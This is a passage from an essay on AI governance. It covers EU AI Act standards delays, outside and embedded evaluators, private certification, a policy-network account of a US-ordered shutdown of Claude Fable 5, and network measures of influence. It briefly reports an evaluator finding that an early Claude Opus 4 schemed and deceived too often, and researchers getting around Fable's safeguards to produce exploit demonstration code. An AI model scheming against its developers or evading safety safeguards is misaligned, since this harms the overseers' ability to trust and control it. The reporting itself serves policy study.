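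Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, was cited eleven weeks later. By then, the EU's "Digital Omnibus" regulation had already postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as recruitment and policing. It also postponed those for AI in products such as toys and medical devices by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the purpose was to allow time for harmonised standards and other support.

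By Dahl's test, JTC 21 influenced when the duties start if the EU would have kept the original date had the standards been ready. The order of events suggests that JTC 21 did have this influence. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission publicly refused. In November, when the standards were further behind, the Commission proposed a delay. Under its proposal, the duties would start once standards and other support were available, or on fixed later dates if these were not ready in time.

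The unfinished standards were one of several causes of the delay. Companies and the US government had kept pressing for looser rules, and the Commission was late with guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) says the missing guidance and standards made the August deadline unrealistic for many businesses. Still, it seems unlikely that the EU would have granted a sixteen-month delay if it could not have pointed to unfinished standards.

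Nobody has shown that JTC 21 wanted the delay. Its lateness therefore counts as influence if influence only means that the decision would otherwise have been different, but not under Dahl's later definition, which covers only outcomes the actor prefers. The committee also couldn't change the date on its own. The European Parliament and the Council had to pass a regulation to do that, and they chose fixed dates instead of the Commission's conditional ones. If the remaining standards are also late, the duties will apply anyway unless legislators intervene again.

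JTC 21's standard EN 18286 took about three years and five months from request to citation, which is faster than the European average. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) reports that a European standard takes about six years on average, which the Commission wants to cut to four. The original timetable left three years and two months between the request and the start of the duties, so even a standard finished in four years would have been late. The Commission also proposes to let companies use some interim results to show conformity, which would make it harder for a slow committee to delay a law.

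### Other rule-writers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and what records they keep. An auditor can certify a company against it, and Anthropic has had a certificate since January 2025. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees considered such uptake the exception among international AI standards, partly because industry groups and governments publish competing documents. The certificate also reveals little about deployment, since a lab could hold it whether it sold a hacking model to anyone or withheld the model entirely.

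NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, is voluntary, and NIST has no power to regulate AI developers. NIST does not fit Green's categories because it is a public body, but its framework spread much like an entrepreneurial standard. Texas later gave the framework some legal effect.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, writes guidance for its members. It advises that developers "may engage" outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which leaves the choice of assessor and timing to the developer. Such guidance can spread good methods between labs, but this wording does little to stop a lab from skipping an inconvenient test.

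Shared protocols depend less on goodwill, because a developer who doesn't use the common one loses access to the tools built for it. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a common way to connect models to outside tools, such as a calendar or a company database. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, though no law required them to, and Anthropic later handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Agents have increased the need for standards that connect AI systems, because they act through other companies' software. Roberts and Ziosi had seen little demand for such standards, since "AI is not like a rail gauge". Because developers have reason to adopt the protocol, the people who write it can affect safeguards. They recommend, for example, that a person should always be able to refuse an action a model tries to take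 through a tool, but a developer can leave that safeguard out and still connect.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should standardise well-established matters, leave the newest technical questions to faster institutions, and work with those institutions as partners. For frontier models, these institutions include evaluators.

### What outside evaluators can get a lab to do

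An evaluator tests a model for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, or checks a company's safety procedures. Its leverage comes from its skill and reputation, which a lab needs if outsiders are to believe the lab's claims about safety. But the lab controls access to the model, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, the paper proposes a common scale for describing access.

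OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It describes their work as a supplement to tests under its own framework and has not given them a vote on release. The clearest case of an evaluator advising against release involves Anthropic, which disclosed in May 2025 that Apollo Research had recommended against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's advice came first and went straight to the developer, which satisfies both of Dahl's conditions. But Anthropic's own testers were also finding faults in early versions, so the company might have fixed this one anyway.

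The terms on which outside evaluators can publish matter as much as their access. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on an open-weight model in 2025 and made 17 recommendations. METR (2025) disclosed that its agreement required OpenAI to approve the published account. Seven months later, METR was free to be blunter about another lab, Anthropic. METR (2026) found that the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

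An evaluator with full access could still pass a model that later misbehaves. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make results informative about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, says that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

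On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, which includes a voluntary commitment to an outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. The letter was an attempt at what Emerson calls coalition, since a lab can easily replace one evaluator that insists on strict terms but not all of the respected ones.

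On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal. METR was then the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

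OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator and lab | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices, risks and incidents | Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; staff conversations stay unpublished unless OpenAI attests to them or Apollo can establish the finding independently |
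| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, can talk only to certain staff, and have no brief to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That criticism seems fair, although OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans a second Transluce study that would cover how test results inform release decisions. OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord, as ITPro's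 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes.

Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. Between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, colleagues who saw the dismissals have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

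The new arrangements have not yet visibly changed a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it signed, too soon for the embedded assessors to have affected the decision.

### State-recognised private governance

A lab can end a voluntary arrangement or let it lapse. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a firmer basis. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and a developer could choose to join one. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for harm) over customers' misuse of its models. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to write ransomware and attacked a hospital with it, the hospital could not recover damages from the developer for that misuse. The protection would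 presumably not cover incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, where no customer misused anything.

Ball wants the bodies to oversee whole companies, because developers update models almost weekly and any threshold for a "frontier model" soon goes out of date. He wants several bodies so that different methods can compete. He expects a single government regulator to adapt too slowly.

Whether developers would join depends on the liability they could avoid. If *q* is the yearly chance of a serious misuse claim, *r* the chance that a court would hold the developer responsible, *L* the damages and *C* the yearly cost of certification, joining pays on these grounds alone when

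q × r × L > C

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 2 percent, *L* is $1 billion and *C* is $5 million. If courts always held developers responsible, certification would save a developer $20 million a year, and it would join. If courts did so only one time in ten, certification would save $2 million, which is less than *C*, and the developer would stay out. Private certifiers would therefore have little leverage unless courts held developers responsible fairly often.

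California's SB 813 began from a similar idea, with support from Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow. The bill's 2025 draft let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and gave certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. That would make bad auditors easier to find, but it gives developers no reward for hiring good ones. Illinois's SB 315 makes audits mandatory, so a careless developer couldn't opt out as it could under Ball's proposal. But a developer that has to buy an audit and gains nothing from a strict one has an incentive to look for a lenient auditor.

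### Capture and expertise

The main objection to all these arrangements is capture, in which the companies under scrutiny come to control those who set or check the rules. It can happen through committee seats, as critics fear at JTC 21, through fees, as with Accenture, or through ownership. In February 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute chose a private company as its first independent evaluator, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Four months later Meta, which trains its own frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale. Competition between certifiers is another danger, because developers can choose the most lenient one. Ball acknowledges this risk of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it.

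Defenders reply that regulators could not write such rules alone. Most people who know how to test a frontier model work at labs or at a few small evaluators, and Roberts and Ziosi note that citing standards lets regulators use this expertise without recreating it. This is a good argument for including industry experts in writing the rules, but a weaker one for giving them most of the seats or letting a lab choose and pay its own examiner.

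Legislators can write some protections against capture without technical expertise. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress in 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Legislators could apply the same rule to AI evaluators without knowing how to test a model.

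## Policy networks and the shutdown of Fable 5

In June 2026, according to unnamed sources, Amazon told the US government about a fault in the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. About a day later, Anthropic switched the model off for every user in the world. The Commerce Department used export-control law to bring about the shutdown, but the law does not explain why officials acted that day or why they listened to Amazon. Political scientists study such ties between governments and outside organisations as policy networks.

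### Resources and exchange

The political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes developed his version of the theory to explain how central and local government in Britain dealt with each other. He defined a policy network as a cluster of organisations connected by resource dependencies and separated from other clusters by breaks in those dependencies. A farmers' union, for example, belongs to the agriculture network if the agriculture ministry needs its help to run a subsidy scheme. The network does not extend to the defence ministry if nobody there needs anything from the union.

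Rhodes, in *Network Governance and the Differentiated Polity*, recalls that a research panel commissioned the work in 1978, and he still places exchange at the heart of the theory. Emerson had already explained power by dependence. Rhodes applied a similar idea to whole groups of organisations, including government departments, and named five kinds of resource that they exchange:

- legal authority, such as the Commerce Department's power to require an export licence;
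- money, such as a cloud company's investment in a lab;
- legitimacy, which Rhodes called a political resource, meaning that others accept an actor's right to decide or to be heard;
- information, such as a report on a model's weaknesses;
- organisation, meaning the staff, equipment and control of operations that it takes to get something done, such as a lab's ability to cut off a user.

According to Compston (2009), officials need information, legitimacy, help with carrying out policy and allies against rival departments, while interest groups want access and concessions. Rhodes compared their relationship to a game in which the players use their resources to gain influence and try not to become dependent on each other.

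### Closed communities and open issue networks

In 1992 David Marsh and Rhodes described a range of networks, with policy communities at one end and issue networks at the other. In a policy community, a few organisations that agree on the basics bargain with each other for years. In an issue network, many groups come and go, and they often disagree. The table compares their criteria with how Washington handled the release of frontier models in 2026.

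| Criterion | Policy community | Issue network | Washington on model releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of members | Very few; members keep some groups out | Many | Community: a few companies and departments |
| Main interests | Economic or professional | Every affected interest | Community: AI companies and security officials |
| Contact | Frequent, on everything relevant | Rises and falls | Community: weeks of close work on one executive order |
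| Continuity | Members, values and results last | Access comes and goes | Issue network: Anthropic's standing changed within months |
| Consensus | Members share values and accept results | Some agreement, constant conflict | Issue network: Anthropic obeyed the order but rejected the process |
| Resources | Every member has something to exchange | Some have little, and officials mainly consult them | Community: labs have models and expertise, officials have legal power |
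| Control within organisations | Leaders can commit their members | Varies | Mixed: companies act as one, but departments may not |
| Power | Rough balance, and all can gain | Unequal, and one side gains at another's expense | Mostly issue network: officials could remove a product overnight |

Anthropic's changing position shows how unstable the network was. In February, after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Yet according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company spent the ten weeks to the end of June working with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies on the approach behind a 2 June executive order.

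Washington's network for release decisions is therefore about as small as a policy community, but its members lack the agreement normally found in one. AI bills and state laws have drawn in trade associations, privacy groups and politicians from many states, so the network around legislation looks much more like an issue network. A company with little hope of stopping a bill might still be able to affect a release by calling the right official.

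### From release to restoration

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic first described what followed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Most of the evidence about the hours before the directive comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

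| When (Eastern time) | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials about a way around Fable's safeguards | Unnamed sources; Amazon will not discuss it |
| 11–12 June | At least five other companies also call officials | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw Fable, without success | Unnamed official |
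| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models | Unnamed source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The export-control directive arrives | Anthropic; a US official confirmed the directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable | Axios |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government | Court complaint |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
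| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | Anthropic and the Commerce Secretary |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

The directive barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company cut everyone off. A lab with such a check might have kept its American customers.

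The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls this the first known use of US export-control powers of its kind. It worked within hours because customers reached Fable over the internet and had no copies of their own. Solicitors Journal (2026) contrasts this with the 1990s export controls on strong encryption, which failed once people around the world could get the software freely.

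### Amazon's part in the decision

Anthropic has publicly disclosed that Amazon researchers wrote a report on a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the government knew of the report before it issued the directive. Anthropic did not say in its account who gave the report to the government.

Accounts of the rest of Amazon's role rely on anonymous sources. According to GeekWire, The Information first reported calls between Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and senior officials, citing two people familiar with the conversations. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Jassy had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others about the researchers' findings. Reuters had one source for Jassy's involvement, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). These reports agree, but they may share some sources.

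Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied the calls. Its spokesperson said that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company does not share the details. That wording implies that officials approach Amazon, but Axios's sources say Amazon called the officials. Amazon did more to start the decision if it raised the concern itself than if it only answered a question.

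There is even less evidence about the other companies. Axios counted at least five besides Amazon, while GeekWire's summary of the Axios report includes Amazon in the five. Neither outlet names the other companies or says what they told officials.

### How serious was the finding?

The researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration considered this a national security threat. An unnamed source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the administration, accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions another possible motive, a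 fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the gap, but only anonymous sources support it.

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It then ran its own comparison and found that eight other models, including some of its own older and smaller ones and one from a Chinese lab, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow gap of this kind, no frontier lab could release anything.

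Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and got the report from Anthropic, said that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. Andrew Morris, founder of GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that Fable had found bugs in at least four programs but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information." Neither expert is likely to have seen any secret intelligence that officials held. Jimmy Goodrich, an export-control specialist at the University of California, objected to the order's scope because it barred even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.

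Later testing also supports Anthropic's case. The company reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, specialists in the department that issued the order did not think the original safeguards were weak.

Still, the comparison with other models does not fully answer the officials' worry. A wider gap in Fable's safeguards could have exposed far more than a gap in a weak model's, because it could have given access to the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic had described as better at hacking than almost any human. Nobody had found such a gap, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. Officials who did not know what else the researchers' method could do had some reason to ask for a pause, though the evidence made public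 gives much less support to a ban on all foreign nationals.

### The terms of return

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. In return, according to The Next Web, the company agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic says it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It promised designated government partners early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with help from its engineers in testing them. It also promised to warn officials quickly about serious gaps, show them its threat reports before publication, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary standard for the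 whole industry.

None of these terms deals with nationality. The order had barred foreigners, but Fable returned to users worldwide, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concern about foreign access. The most likely explanation is that nationality was never the main concern. Export-control law covers transfers to foreigners, so an official who wants to use it against a model has to write the order as a restriction on foreigners.

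Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of such gaps with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the proposal, a gap scores higher if it lets users do more than existing tools allow, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to exploit and is easy to find out about. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first criterion. Amazon, whose researchers' report preceded the shutdown, would therefore help decide how seriously the industry and perhaps the government take the next report.

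Legion LegalTech, which builds litigation software on Fable, asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order, saying it had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued in its complaint that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Suing Anthropic would probably have been harder, because AI companies' standard terms often let them suspend a service when the law requires it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left the judge with no order to strike down.

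### Three explanations of the shutdown

Anthropic kept Fable running until it received a binding order and then complied, as would be expected if legal authority alone explained the shutdown. By the unnamed official's account, hours of persuasion on Friday failed, and Fable was gone within five hours of the directive. Authority was almost certainly necessary, but it does little to explain the timing. The Commerce Department had the same powers on 9 June, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. Legal authority also does little to explain why the settlement included computing power for government research.

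A network explanation predicts that officials would act soon after a supplier they trusted gave them new information, and that the parties would settle by exchanging things they needed. The directive came less than a day after Amazon's reported call, which left little time for a long investigation. Amazon had technical skill and, as a shareholder, stood to lose if Anthropic suffered, so its warning would have been more believable than a rival's. The terms of return also fit the prediction, since Anthropic gave the government information, staff and computing power, and got its product back.

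The other callers seriously complicate this account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an order was 0.9 after Amazon and the others called. If the others were only repeating what Amazon had found, the chance without Amazon might have been 0.2, and Dahl's measure of Amazon's power would be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If they had their own evidence, the chance without Amazon might have been 0.8, and Amazon's power would be only 0.1. The case shows that outside information probably mattered, but it won't show how much of the effect was Amazon's until somebody reveals what the other companies said.

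A third possibility is that the administration was pursuing a feud. A feud would likely have led it to treat Anthropic worse than a rival with a similar model, use any available pretext, and be slow to accept a technical fix. Some facts fit this explanation. Only Anthropic received such an order, and the order was much broader than the finding seemed to justify. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump's feud with AI company Anthropic keeps heating up* also reports that, while the company's staff were trying to settle the matter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out.

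Other facts count against the feud as the explanation for the shutdown. A government looking for a pretext could have objected before the launch. Reuters reported that relations had been improving in parts of the administration, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had a fix. An official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because no other company's model had passed the level set by Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration.

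A partial test of that claim came in late June, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to. Officials were therefore willing to restrict a company with which they had no comparable quarrel, though by request rather than by order. The difference may reflect hostility to Anthropic, or only that OpenAI agreed and Anthropic had refused. OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic lose a product for refusing. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House" and called the result a licensing regime in all but name.

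Authority best explains why Anthropic complied, and new information best explains why officials acted on 12 June rather than three days earlier. The feud is the weakest of the three explanations for the shutdown, but it may help explain why officials moved from a request to a sweeping order in one afternoon.

### Is the network only a metaphor?

The explanation based on Amazon's information uses the word "network" but may not need it. Dowding (1995) argued in *Model or Metaphor?* that policy networks began as a metaphor and that scholars had mistaken a way of labelling cases for a theory. He thought that the members' resources and bargaining explain both the policy and the shape of the network.

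One of Dowding's examples is the privatisation of water in Britain. The organisations in a closed policy community could not agree on how to regulate the new companies, so environmental groups and the European Community got involved. With an election approaching, the government gave up on consensus and created a National Rivers Authority, around which a new community formed. Dowding objected that the network account describes a community breaking down and an issue network replacing it, but doesn't explain why either happened. He found the same problem in Marsh and Rhodes's criteria, which mix causes with effects. For instance, a network may lack consensus because of its members' interests.

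Dowding wanted researchers to study bargaining resources rather than network types. He listed five: knowledge, legitimate authority, reputation, conditional incentives (threats and offers), and unconditional incentives, which change another actor's situation whatever that actor does. The shutdown fits this scheme. Amazon had knowledge and a reputation for technical skill, and the Commerce Department had authority. Officials made a threat at 1 p.m. and carried it out a few hours later, after it did not change Anthropic's position. Dowding also observed that an elected government can "ride roughshod over any policy community", as British ministers did when they redesigned the health service with little consultation. Similarly, Anthropic had worked closely with the administration for weeks, but this did not protect Fable.

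Marsh and Smith (2000), in *Understanding Policy Networks*, answered critics of the approach with what they called a dialectical model. In this model, the structure of a network affects what its members can do, and the members change the structure. The network also affects, and is affected by, its wider political setting and the policies that come out of it. If Marsh and Smith are right, the outcome of one dispute should alter the network in which the next one takes place.

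Something like that happened within three weeks of the directive. Anthropic agreed to give officials earlier access and faster warnings than before, so officials should depend less on a call from a third company. Amazon joined the group that is writing the severity scale. OpenAI accepted a limit on its next release without being ordered to. A bargaining theorist could describe these changes as players adjusting their resources between rounds, but they are a focus of Marsh and Smith's model from the start, and an account that ends on 12 June would leave them out.

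In *Analysing policy networks*, Kisby defends Marsh and Smith against a later critique by Dowding and adds that certain shared beliefs can themselves be causes. The belief that models like Mythos are a matter of national security seems to have been one such cause. Anthropic had done much to spread this belief by withholding the first Mythos from general release in April. The belief helps explain why a finding that looked routine to security experts alarmed officials, but a list of each side's resources would probably leave it out.

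But the dialectical model tends to emphasise insiders. *Policy Networks and the GM Crops Issue* (Toke and Marsh, 2003) found this when it applied the model to British policy on genetically modified crops, although the model did help explain how the network changed. The same weakness matters here because almost everything published about 12 June comes from insiders. Some outlets credited the reversal partly to criticism from industry and fear of foreign competition, but no official has confirmed this, so the influence of outsiders is easy to underrate.

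The evidence on the shutdown itself favours Dowding, because authority, knowledge and a threat explain most of it. The aftermath gives Marsh and Smith some support. A better test would compare two actors with similar resources but different ties. For example, if a little-known security firm had sent officials the same report as Amazon and been ignored, Dowding could say that the firm lacked Amazon's reputation, and Marsh and Smith could say that it lacked Amazon's connections. These explanations are hard to tell apart unless somebody measures the connections separately. Dowding accepted that formal network analysis, which does measure them, could make ties an explanation in their own right, though he expected little from it.

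## How influence is measured

Several sources told journalists about Amazon's warning over Fable 5, which is the only reason people can debate how much it mattered. Most attempts to influence a deployment leave less evidence. Researchers who study lobbying have the same problem. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) sorts their methods into three types: asking insiders who has influence, comparing outcomes with what each group wanted, and tracing the steps of a decision. He finds shortcomings in all three but thinks researchers should not exaggerate the difficulty of measuring influence.

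### Three methods and their errors

The quickest method is to ask officials, executives and lobbyists whose views counted. Insiders know about calls and meetings that outsiders don't. But they may report an actor's reputation instead of its influence, and may have their own reasons for naming one actor over another. For example, when Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit, its president credited the Guardian. He had little reason to credit protesting employees too, because that might have encouraged them.

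One way to measure influence is to record what each actor said it wanted and compare that with the outcome. *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* (Vannoni 2026) reports that researchers have largely converged on this method, known as preference attainment. It uses public documents and can cover many decisions at once. Its typical error is to give actors credit for luck. For example, it would give a perfect score to Dahl's man on the street corner, who orders drivers to keep to the right when they would do so anyway.

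*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success also depend on whether they consider the reversion point, which is the outcome if nobody makes a decision. In the EU's delay to its high-risk AI rules, for example, company heads asked for 24 months and got 16 for uses such as recruitment. The reversion point was no delay. Suppose that a trade association had asked for 12 months. It would have ended up closer to its goal than the companies did to theirs, 4 months away compared with 8. But compared with no delay, the decision would have brought the association only 8 months closer to its goal, while it brought the companies 16 months closer to theirs.

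Neither calculation shows that the companies or the association caused the delay. The method also cannot score JTC 21, the standards committee that was running late, because nobody knows what it wanted.

Process tracing reconstructs a decision from documents and interviews, and looks for evidence that one explanation predicts and its rivals do not. The hour-by-hour account of the Fable shutdown is an example. Researchers risk treating the recorded steps as the whole story, but a lab that anticipates an objection may leave no record of doing so. They can also easily arrange known events into a plausible story that leaves out another cause. Because each case takes so much work, researchers seldom trace enough of them to know whether a result is typical.

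### Why the most central actor may not be the strongest

Network analysts measure who is well placed to influence others, which is easier than finding out who did. They draw each actor as a point and each tie as a line. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be 1 if actors *i* and *j* have a tie and 0 if they do not. An actor's degree centrality is its number of ties:

degree(*i*) = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ

Betweenness centrality measures how often an actor lies on the shortest path between two others. If σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between *s* and *t*, and σₛₜ(*i*) is the number of those that pass through *i*, then

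betweenness(*i*) = Σ σₛₜ(*i*) ÷ σₛₜ, added up over all pairs of other actors

In a line of five people, A1–B1–C–B2–A2, C lies on the paths between four pairs (A1 and B2, A1 and A2, B1 and B2, B1 and A2), so its betweenness is 4. B1 lies only on the paths from A1 to the other three people, so its betweenness is 3, as is B2's. The people at the ends have a betweenness of 0. C therefore appears to have the best position.

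Karen Cook, Emerson and colleagues (1983) tested this by having people bargain in such a network. Neighbours could divide 24 points between them, and each person could make only one deal per round. Some other deals were worth only 8 points. Bonacich (1987) reports in *Power and Centrality* that the B positions did best. They averaged 15.43 points in deals with the As and 13.97 in deals with C, compared with 12 for an even split. In computer simulations of this network and three larger ones, the positions corresponding to B also earned the most.

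The reason is that somebody has to miss out, since five people can make at most two of the 24-point deals in a round. Every possible pair of deals includes both Bs, so A1, C and A2 compete for two partners and each has reason to accept a worse split. C has as many potential partners as B1 does, but both of C's can deal with someone else, whereas one of B1's, A1, can deal only with B1. This is Emerson's idea of dependence applied to a whole network.

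Bonacich built the idea into a measure in which an actor's score depends on its partners' scores:

*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ(α + β*c*ⱼ)

The constant α only sets the scale. If β is positive, well-connected partners raise an actor's score, which suits a network that passes on information. If β is negative, such partners lower the score, which suits bargaining. With β at 0 and α at 1, the measure equals degree. The table gives the scores for the line of five, with α at 1.

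| Measure | A1 | B1 | C | B2 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Bonacich, β = 0.2 | 1.59 | 2.95 | 3.18 | 2.95 | 1.59 |
| Bonacich, β = −0.2 | 0.68 | 1.59 | 1.36 | 1.59 | 0.68 |
| Bonacich, β = −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both negative values rank the Bs highest, as in the experiments. But at −0.5, C is no stronger than the As, even though the Bs got less from C than from the As. A value of −0.2 fits better because it ranks C between the As and the Bs.

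One weakness of the Bonacich power measure is that users must choose a value for β. Rodan, in *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure*, found little guidance in the literature on how to do so, and one statistical program's manual page on RDocumentation warns that scores can be unstable when β changes, particularly when β is negative.

The right sign for β also depends on what moves through the network. A negative β suits the market for scarce chips, because a chip that Nvidia sells to one cloud company cannot go to another. Warnings about a model's safeguards can go to any number of officials, so they call for a positive β. No single score can therefore rank everyone in the AI industry by power. Bonacich also cautioned that his measure ignores the value of what people exchange and can mislead when actors differ in other ways, as chip designers and small software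 firms do.

### Mapping the AI industry from public documents

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, by Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), is the largest recent attempt to draw the network. They started with 36 model providers, from OpenAI and Google to small labs such as Reka, and ran automated Google searches, month by month, for news of each one's partnerships and deals. The searches returned more than 13,000 documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026.

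A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read each document twice and extracted every relationship between two named actors. It recorded the relationship's type, its direction, whether it was established, proposed or over, and a quotation as evidence. The types include investment, provision (supplying goods, services or access), ownership, partnership, evaluation, employment, regulation and dispute. The data cover about 9,700 organisations. For most of their analysis, the researchers kept the 4,520 that appeared at least three times and counted each type of relationship between two organisations at most once per month, which left 37,472 relationships.

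In a manual check of 50 extracted relationships, 45 were right on every point checked, one had the wrong status, and four could not be verified. That is a good result, but such a check cannot reveal relationships that the search or the language model missed.

These are the six companies with the most established ties, excluding regulation and disputes:

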